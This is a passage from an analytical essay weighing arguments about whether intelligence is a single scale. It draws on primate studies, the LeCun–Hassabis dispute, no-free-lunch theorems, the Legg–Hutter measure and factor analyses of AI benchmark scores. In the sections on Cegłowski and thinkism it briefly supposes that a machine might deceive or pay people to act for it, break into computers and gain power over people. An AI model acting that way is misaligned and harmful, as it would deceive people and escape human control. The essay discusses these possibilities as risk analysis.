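For primates, however, some evidence was already a decade old when he wrote. In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (2006), Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson pooled published experiments on many kinds of primate. The problems included using tools, keeping track of hidden objects and learning that a rule had been reversed. Some kinds of primate did better across the different types of problem, with the great apes ahead of other primates. If each kind had its own specialities, the ranking would have changed from one type of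 problem to the next, but there was little sign of this.

People who do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed research on whether the same pattern appears among individuals of other species. They found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with a general factor, but warned that researchers still had to show that this factor measured general intelligence.

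Critics have good reasons for doubt. A bold or hungry animal may do well on every test that offers food, however well it reasons. The factor also fails to appear in some large studies. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that no general factor emerged when researchers gave apes and children a long series of tests. The choice of test can also make an animal's abilities look much better or worse. In *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test*, Sehner, Mobili and colleagues (2025) found that the monkeys did very well on that test but poorly on a classical memory task.

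Kelly's critics can make their case without the general factor, which describes how scores vary together. One species can outperform another on every test even if individuals' scores are uncorrelated across those tests. The pooled experiments are more relevant, and they support a rough order among primates. This falls far short of a ranking of all animals, but Kelly did not allow even this much.

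### Toddlers and apes

The tests that produced no general factor came from Herrmann, Call and colleagues' *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), the best-known study of how human minds differ from those of other apes. The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, too young to read or attend school. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as judging quantities, finding hidden things and working out causes. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a gesture or understanding what someone was trying to do.

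| Average share of correct answers | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 percent | 74 percent |
| Chimpanzees | 68 percent | 36 percent |
| Orangutans | 59 percent | 33 percent |

If humans simply had more general brainpower than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Tomasello and Moll conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply "more cerebral horsepower".

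The tie on the physical tests is not very surprising, because the researchers picked children of that age for having physical skills about level with those of chimpanzees, as Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) noted. Most of the chimpanzees were also much older than the children. The study shows that social skills come first in human development, but it cannot show that adult chimpanzees are as good with physical problems as adult humans, who are plainly better.

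In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with apes of the same age, from two to four. According to Read and colleagues, the children did better on social tests at every age. On physical tests the two groups did equally well at age two, but the children then improved and the apes did not, so the human advantage became broader after that age.

This might be because human brains mature differently, or because a four-year-old has had two more years of being shown things by adults. Tests on adults are even harder to interpret. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) points out that culture affects almost every part of human thinking, so comparing animals with adult humans mixes up what people are born with and what they learn.

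### Accumulated knowledge

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on the 2007 study, thinks these early social skills explain much of what humans have achieved. A child who can imitate and read intentions can learn what other people already know. On his account, each generation starts with the knowledge of the last one and adds a little, so farming, metalwork and medicine could develop over thousands of years without anyone being clever enough to invent them alone.

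The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The Aboriginal people who lived there ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers ate it without following the full local method, grew weaker and died. They had human brains but lacked the local knowledge they needed to survive there.

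Chimpanzees have some culture too. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, used camera traps in Senegal to record wild chimpanzees fishing for termites, ants and algae with tools. The cameras recorded 33 tool transfers, mostly between mothers and their offspring. After a transfer, the giver fished less and the receiver fished more. Hernandez-Aguilar counts this as a type of teaching. Chimpanzees can therefore pass skills on, but they have not built up anything comparable to human technology.

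The cultural account fits the history of human power better than one based on individual brains. People with brains much like ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were no great threat to chimpanzees as a species. The farmers, loggers and hunters who threaten chimpanzees today are not born much cleverer than their distant ancestors, and the loggers did not have to invent the chainsaws they use. Chimpanzees have existed even longer without developing such tools, which suggests that human minds were necessary for this outcome, though they took a very long time to produce it.

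This mostly changes the explanation of the human advantage over chimpanzees, from solving problems alone to acquiring, storing and adding to what others have found out. The chimpanzee reply still answers the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because one mind can be better than another at learning from others. Predicting what a machine could do to people then requires asking how well it would learn from others and build on what they know.

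In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski uses the cultural account to argue against worrying about AI. He complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when it is spread across a civilisation. He cites the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant shipwrecked professor can make a radio from coconuts but cannot build a boat. Similarly, he says, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to start making microchips again if they were stuck on a desert island.

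Cegłowski is right that a lone genius without tools or suppliers is not very powerful, but a machine connected to the internet is not isolated in that way. Chimpanzees could never read human books, so human culture gave them no help against humans. AI developers, however, train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and a skill that one copy of a program has learned can be given to another by copying a file. According to the cultural account, humans became powerful by learning from others and passing on what they learned, and these machines have advantages at both. Cegłowski's point still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a technician's feel for an unreliable machine, and to everything that depends on factories and the people who run them.

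### Hawking's cat and the Australian emus

Cegłowski also offers several animal stories in which the cleverer side fails to get its way. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI would begin without a body and would have to talk people into helping it.

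The story shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee success at any particular task. It is a poor model of an AI talking to people, though, because cats don't understand speech. In practice, Hawking would have got the cat to the vet by persuading a person to pick it up. An AI that needed people to do physical work could similarly make arguments, offer money or deceive them. Cegłowski answers that a large enough gap in intelligence might leave a machine no more able to think like a human than people are to think like a cat. This is possible for an alien mind, but less likely for one that has learned from billions of pages of human writing.

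In Cegłowski's next story, the cat's owner is a burly Albert Einstein. He can grab the cat by brute force, but the cat might do well in the fight. Cegłowski says that such force has nothing to do with intelligence. For humans it usually does, because people use thick gloves, a towel, a sedative in the food or a trap, and no cat could have designed the carrier. Over a longer period, people have far more control than cats, since they decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they can breed.

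The emus are Cegłowski's best example because, unlike in his other examples, the humans had an army. In 1932 the Australian government sent soldiers with machine guns to Western Australia to kill emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered into small groups, the guns were of little use, and the soldiers eventually left, so Cegłowski concludes that the emus won.

After that campaign against the emus failed, the authorities turned to bounties, which hunters claimed for about 57,000 birds in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. Settlers and sealers had already wiped out the emus on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century, without soldiers or much planning. Many emus still live on the mainland, partly because the country is vast and nobody has tried very hard to get rid of them.

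A better version of Cegłowski's argument would use rats. People are far more intelligent than rats and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, but every large city still has them. Rats breed quickly, eat almost anything and live in places that people find hard to reach. Chimpanzees breed slowly and need forests, so they suffer whenever people want the land. How a less intelligent species fares therefore depends a great deal on what it needs and whether the more intelligent one wants the same thing. Humans breed slowly too, and most rely on farms, power stations and water supplies. But they can recognise a threat and organise against it, which neither rats nor chimpanzees can do on a large scale.

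Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was his roommate, who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. Many people could tell a similar story, and the cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. But the roommate lacked motivation, and companies train AI agents to keep working at the tasks they receive. Differences among people are also a weak guide to differences between species. All people can draw on roughly the same stock of tools and knowledge, so being slightly cleverer than others brings only a small advantage, and even the least gifted adult with a rifle is a danger to any chimpanzee.

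### Thinkism

Kelly's objection to "thinkism", the idea that progress needs only more intelligence, is more serious than the animal stories. In The Technium he argues that no AI could study all past experiments on nuclear fission and then produce a working fusion reactor in a day. It would need new experiments, and many kinds of experiment cannot be hurried. For instance, researchers testing a drug against ageing have to wait for the patients to age.

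Kelly argues that a machine could not replace experiments with simulations. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers have to check against reality whether the missing part mattered. He thinks an AI building a smarter AI would likewise need data and trial and error, so he sees no reason to expect a sudden explosion of intelligence.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. Even with a machine that thought infinitely fast, development would still take six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

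But the calculation assumes that the machine would run the same experiments as people. A better scientist also chooses better experiments and abandons hopeless ones sooner. If this halved the waiting time, the drug would take three years. With enough laboratories, the machine could also run many experiments at once. Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, though he rejects the idea of instant progress. Someone can worry about losing control of AI without believing in instant progress, because any government would find it hard to keep up with ten years of research done in three.

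Thinkism also describes some fields better than others. Mathematicians don't need equipment like particle colliders, and programmers can test most code in seconds. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers and go faster with more of them, but large training runs still take months and cost a lot of money.

The objection that experiments are slow matters most when a machine would need new science to gain power over people. Europeans often conquered other societies with ships, guns and alliances they already had. A machine might likewise rely on known techniques, such as breaking into computers, making money or persuading people to act for it. Slow experiments would not delay these, but locked doors, suspicious colleagues and a shortage of willing helpers might.

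## The claim that no intelligence is general

In his 2017 essay, Kelly also objects that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. He writes in The Technium that human intelligence sits in a corner of the space of possible minds and was shaped by millions of years of surviving on this planet. If he is right, companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI) have misunderstood the human intelligence they want to match.

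In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

### LeCun against Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. LeCun says people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example is chess, where a good player has to explore a huge tree of possible moves and replies. Brains are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it, so "we suck" at chess compared with computers. LeCun argues that people still feel their intelligence is general because they judge themselves only on problems they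 can conceive of.

LeCun has supported this last step with a calculation. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. If every fibre is either on or off, the number of possible signals, *N*, is 2 to the power of a million. There are then 2^*N* possible rules that answer yes or no to each signal. A brain whose connections stored *M* bits could follow at most 2^*M* of them. Even if *M* were ten thousand trillion, it would have only 17 digits, while *N* has about 301,000. Brains can therefore learn almost none of the possible rules. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show a limit specific to humans, because it applies to every computer that anyone could build.

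Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory, with enough data, learn "anything computable given enough time and memory". He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any computation. On the chess example, Hassabis said that the world champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but that it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

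LeCun developed his rejoinder with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They write that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". Kelly made much the same point in 2017, when he complained that arguments from universal computation ignore how long a computation takes.

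LeCun and Kelly are more convincing on this point. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is much stronger because it concerns what people have actually done with limited brains. People did not evolve to do algebra or design aircraft, yet they learn both within a few years. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn a wide range of things and object only to calling this range general.

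Much of the quarrel is about a word, and LeCun is right about how people use it. Cheng (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on Hassabis's changing forecasts, writes that Hassabis requires an AGI to have the full range of the human brain's cognitive abilities and to be capable of original thought. One test Hassabis proposes is to give a machine only the science known before 1901 and see whether it can arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both requirements take humans as the standard, as LeCun complained. But a badly chosen name can still refer to something real. The word "atom", for example, comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but it refers to real things that can be split.

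The two men disagree less about current technology than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 each said separately that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it. By October, according to Cheng, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

### No free lunch

Both sides of the dispute refer to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. They proved that any two search methods have the same average performance when every possible problem counts equally, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues use this result to reject any definition of AGI that requires skill at everything computable.

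The smallest example has two boxes, A and B, each containing either a 0 or a 1. There are four ways to fill them. Someone who wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible has to choose which box to open first.

| Contents of A and B | Boxes opened, starting with A | Boxes opened, starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 (no 1 found) | 2 (no 1 found) |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
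| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Starting with B takes one fewer step in the second row and one more in the third, so neither order is better on average. Learning doesn't help either. If A contains a 1, B is still as likely to contain a 0 as a 1, so any rule for guessing B from A will be right half the time. The same is true with a million boxes, however intelligent the guesser is.

But the averages are equal only because each row counts equally. Suppose that whoever fills the boxes never puts a lone 1 in A, and that the second row comes up half the time and the first and last rows a quarter each. Starting with A now takes 1.75 steps on average, and starting with B takes 1.25. Or suppose that the two boxes match nine times out of ten. Then anyone who has seen A can guess B with 90 percent accuracy. (The theorem for search can survive some unequal odds. In this example it needs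 only the two middle rows to be equally likely. With more boxes, the odds must stay the same however the contents are shuffled among the boxes.)

Real-world problems are very unlike a random sample of all possible problems. If they were a random sample, nearly every picture would look like the static on an untuned television, because most arrangements of pixels have no pattern. Computer scientists can make this precise by measuring how far a file can be compressed. Fewer than one in a thousand of all possible files of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to generate them. Yet *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets compress very well. The paper found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, and that language models have this bias even before training, when their settings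 are random. It also found that in networks designed for images, this bias helps with tables of data quite unlike images.

A single preference for simple patterns can help with a great many tasks. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, suggests that the world has such patterns because functions that a computer can calculate efficiently are built up from simpler parts, which a learner can pick up. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible "absurd when applied to any real world situations". If that assumption held, nobody could learn anything from experience.

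LeCun's own example shows how much people depend on the world's structure. He imagines a surgeon scrambling the fibres of a baby's optic nerve, so that neighbouring points in the scene reach distant parts of the brain. LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see well, because neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours. He takes this as proof that human vision is specialised. Human vision is specialised, but for a world in which nearby points tend to belong to the same object, and that covers every place people have ever looked.

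### Legg and Hutter's measure

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis mentioned has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with him, and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) after collecting some 70 informal definitions. They wanted to measure how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of poker. The score of an agent π is

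Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is limited. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. These weights favour agents that try simple explanations first, and they avoid the no-free-lunch theorems' assumption that all environments are equally likely.

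In theory this is the single scale that Kelly said nobody had, because it gives one number to any agent, animal or machine. But no general procedure can compute *K*, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg co-wrote, concedes that the measure is not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the top score but would need unlimited computing power.

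Jan Leike and Hutter himself raised a deeper objection in 2015. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the ranking of agents depends on which machine is chosen as the reference. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 6. An agent that earns a reward of 1 in the maze and nothing at cards scores 1/8, while an agent that earns 1 at cards and nothing in the maze scores 1/64. On another machine the maze might take 6 bits and the card game 3, which would reverse the two agents' scores.

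Legg and Hutter knew that *K* varies with the machine, but changing machines can alter it only by a limited number of bits, because a program can include a translator from one machine's language to the other's. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but in the formula 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, whose weights a translator can most easily upset. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one remedy Legg and Hutter suggested was to choose the machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice by convention, but having few states doesn't make a machine a better standard for which environments are simple. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*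 (2023) still called the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

In an argument against superintelligence on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that Einstein would score rather low on Legg and Hutter's measure because people are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting the two matching pixels on a television screen. But most possible problems are complex, and the measure gives complex problems so little weight that they have almost no effect on the score. Einstein might still score low for some other reason, though nobody can calculate whether he would.

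Kelly can fairly cite the problem with reference machines in support of his doubts about a single scale, because the mathematics still requires a choice of weights. Dominance needs no weights, but it doesn't help when the comparison covers every computable environment. If two agents ever act differently, somebody could design an environment that rewards either one's action and punishes the other's, so neither agent can be at least as good everywhere. Even with this measure, then, somebody has to choose the relevant environments, as Russell chose the relevant dimensions.

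### Specialists and a "do everything" mind

Kelly's remaining argument, drawn from engineering, is that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once, so a general tool has to compromise. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs adequately and none very well, and concludes that a big "do everything" mind can't match specialised agents at their own tasks.

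Goldfeder and colleagues support this claim with evidence from machine learning. AlphaFold made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that task. When a network learns several tasks together, they can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. Many large models also send different inputs to different internal parts, so a system that looks general from outside may be partly a collection of specialized parts. The paper argues that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should go to separate AI systems.

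There is a lot of truth in this claim. With a fixed amount of computing power, a system that works on one problem will usually beat a similar system that also works on a thousand others. But tasks often share parts. Someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again to study law or chemistry, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat the leading specialised program in each. This counts against the idea that general methods must lose, though AlphaZero also supports specialised training because it trained a separate network for each game.

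In 2017 Hoel described one AI flying a plane and another filtering spam, and expected this division of labour to continue. In a later note he admitted that single systems now did very well at multiple tasks without the switching he had described, and said he expected to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

A generalist can also use specialists. A person with a calculator does arithmetic as well as the calculator, and an AI that can run a chess program can play chess as well as that program. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. People facing such a system would have little reason to care whether it was a single mind or a combination of many.

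Even if specialists always win at their own tasks, one machine might still be better than humans at most things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer has 100 units of computing power and that matching a human at any one task takes 1 unit. A specialist with all 100 units is far ahead of everyone at its task. A generalist that spreads the same units over 50 tasks has 2 for each, so it loses to a specialist at every task but still beats the human at all 50.

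Hoel missed this distinction when he compared superintelligence to a "superorganism" that would outdo all living things in their own environments, hardier than a tardigrade and better at hunting than orcas. He is right that no such organism could exist. But humans are not superorganisms either, and they have driven many species to extinction even though other animals are better adapted to places such as deep-sea vents. A reader of his blog replied that, despite no free lunch, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader accepted that trade-offs must begin somewhere, since nothing can be perfect at everything, but saw no reason why they should begin at the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if no possible machine could surpass it.

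The argument that superintelligence could be dangerous requires only a machine that far exceeds humans at most of the tasks that matter for getting things done. The machine doesn't have to be the best at every task or able to learn every computable function. Kelly's point about trade-offs and LeCun's point that humans can solve only a tiny fraction of problems are objections to those stronger ideas. If anything, LeCun's point should make the weaker idea more believable, because the narrower and more accidental human abilities are, the more room a machine has to do better.

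Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", as well as at useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. A system that met this definition could quickly become a superintelligence in the sense that worries Russell.

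Specialisation could still make AI safer in practice. A program that only predicts protein shapes doesn't make plans, and a world of such programs, each with a person in charge, would be less dangerous than one with machines that pursue goals across many fields. Kelly might be right that engineers will find narrow tools cheaper and better. But that is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and companies also have reasons to want one system that can run a whole project.

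LeCun's own lack of worry rests on a separate argument, which he gave on the podcast, that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. In October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was still unconcerned. His argument may be right, but it is about what machines will want, and he could make it just as well if general intelligence existed.

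## What AI test scores show about a single scale

Kelly wrote in 2017 that nobody had a single metric for intelligence. Whether one number can summarise many abilities depends on how those abilities vary together. Researchers can now easily check whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on the rest, because developers and outside testers give new models the same standard tests in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects.

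### One factor in five tests

Researchers usually use principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few numbers while losing as little information as possible. They first rescale the scores so that every test has the same spread, whether it was marked out of 10 or out of 100. The first component is the weighted total of the scores that varies most between models. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on, until there are as many components as tests.

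Each component has an eigenvalue, which shows how much of the variation it accounts for. With five tests, the eigenvalues add up to 5. If the tests were unrelated, each component would have an eigenvalue of 1 and account for a fifth of the variation. If all five tests placed the models in the same order with the same gaps, the first eigenvalue would be 5 and the others would be 0. With two tests, the eigenvalues are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the tests, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly. A correlation of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variation.

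Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to the scores of 19 language models on the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs and graduate-level science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, so one number for each model accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. The second component added 7 percent. In human test scores, the first component, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

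If every pair of tests were equally correlated, an eigenvalue of 4.50 would require a correlation of about 0.875. The five tests count almost equally in the first component, so the result doesn't depend mainly on any one subject. On these tests the models differ mostly in how well they do overall, whereas Kelly expected machine minds to have a great variety of strengths and weaknesses.

### Newer models are better at everything

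If researchers pool AI models from several years, scores on different tests will correlate even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. This is because developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones at many things at once. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age.

This effect can be large. Suppose that scores on two tests are unrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of one point on each test, and that the average score on each test rises by two points a year. Across five years of models, the correlation between the tests would be 8/9, or about 0.89, and the first component would account for 94 percent of the variance.

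Krakauer checked for this by drawing a straight line through the scores on each test over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The time trend accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on individual tests. Removing it lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90 to 77 percent, but every pair of tests still had a positive correlation, so the trend explains only part of the general factor.

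The same problem affects a comparison of a larger collection of tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each pair of tests, Epoch compared how they ranked the models that had taken both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for tests of different subjects as for tests of the same subject. But Epoch warns that tests tend to give similar rankings when the models' release dates span a wide range, since models released far apart will come in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more when only recent models have taken a test.

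Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of the tests.

| Release dates | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 percent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 percent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 percent |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64 percent |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 64 percent to companies beginning to specialise, after they had all followed the same approach of using larger models and more data.

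The last figure is weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer normally compares his results with randomly shuffled scores, but he could not do so with so few models, and he calls the apparent second factor a descriptive observation. The fall between the two middle groups, from 92 to 77 percent on all five tests, is better supported because each group had seven models. There may also be a simpler explanation than specialisation. Once most new models score over 90 percent on a test, the remaining differences are partly due to chance, and chance differences on one test do not predict those on another.

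Krakauer also bases his case for specialisation on the scores that remain after he removes the general factor. Seven of the ten pairs of tests are then negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that getting better at one thing comes at the expense of another. But his method produces negative correlations. If five tests count equally in the general factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so a positive score on one test requires a negative score on another. If the leftover scores are also equally spread on each test, the average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics is still positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that models do have some different strengths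 apart from the general factor.

### Larger collections of tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger sample of 156 models and ten tests, and also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half. That analysis covered a wider range of tests, including some in which models operate a computer or watch videos. Many of the scores were missing, so Epoch estimated them from the scores of similar models. A single large component appeared every time, but the percentages are not directly comparable because each depends on which tests and models the researchers included.

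Epoch also found a smaller second component, which was on the borderline of what could appear by chance. Models score highly on it if they are good at office work and operating a computer but relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, so this component seems to reflect the company's priorities.

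Even a moderate general factor makes dominance much more likely than it is for ten unrelated abilities, where the chance is one in 512. Suppose scores on each of the ten follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The first component then accounts for 55 percent of the variance, close to Epoch's figure, and the chance of dominance rises to two in eleven, or about 18 percent.

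Because the tests agree so well, Epoch combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The current version, according to Epoch AI, uses 41 tests. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on the test is

σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half marks. Some models have taken both an old test and a new one, so Epoch can work out how much harder the new one is and put models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

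Models with similar overall scores have different strengths. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. By November 2026 both companies had released new versions, and Claude Fable 5.2 had set an overall record of 174. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a different index, but GPT-6.2 Astra was better at robotics and at building interactive 3D scenes. Since neither of the two best models is better at everything, Kelly's answer that they are different is a good reply to someone who asks which is smarter. It would be a poor reply if the person were comparing either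 of them with a model from 2023.

### A general factor without a general ability

A general factor in AI test scores does not show that the models have a general ability that makes them good at everything. Suppose rich schools beat poor ones at football, swimming and chess because they pay for more coaches in each. An analysis of many schools' results would find a general factor, even if the coaches at each school had nothing in common except the school's funding.

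In AI, the shared cause may be model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the capabilities researchers extract from test scores are often just a stand-in for size. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so researchers who leave size out of their analysis will mistake it for general ability. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared.

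Scores on different tests can also correlate because the tests require some of the same skills. A science exam and a law exam both require reading, for example. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that enough overlaps of this kind would produce a general factor in human scores without any single general ability.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They settled on a description of the scores with one general factor and a separate factor for each test. They also found that larger models were not better in every way, because gains on one test could come with losses on another. Many of the entries were modified copies of a few original models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

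Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same either way. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on long software tasks did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

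These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the contingent one is right, developers have to pay for every improvement, and progress could slow when spending slows. The difference matters much less to the question of whether "smarter" means anything, because people can say that the rich school is better at sport without knowing why.

### People on the same scale

In September 2026, other researchers extended Epoch's method to place people on the same scale as AI models. They added nine groups, from average humans to committees of experts, and treated each group as if it were another model taking the tests.

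A single scale could not fit all the scores of people and models. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids, but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science. Many models do the opposite. A scale that ranks people above models gets the science scores wrong, and one that ranks models higher gets the puzzle scores wrong. The researchers could put people and models on one scale only by leaving out eight tests that people find easy.

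So the researchers gave each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one. Each test has a difficulty and four weights for how much it depends on each ability. A model does well on a test if its weighted abilities add up to more than the difficulty, with an allowance for lucky guesses. The researchers then used a computer to search for the values that best fit the known scores. Judging by the tests with the largest weights, the four abilities were solving abstract puzzles, knowing science, doing long practical tasks on a computer, and answering questions from older tests. The researchers predicted scores they had held back much better with four abilities than with one.

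The best models scored higher than every group of people on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the best model scored 94.6 percent and experts in the field scored 81.2. On a biology test, the corresponding scores were 87.5 and 60.5 percent. On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably better than average people but still worse than experts. On long practical tasks, they had just about reached the level of a skilled person without special training in the field.

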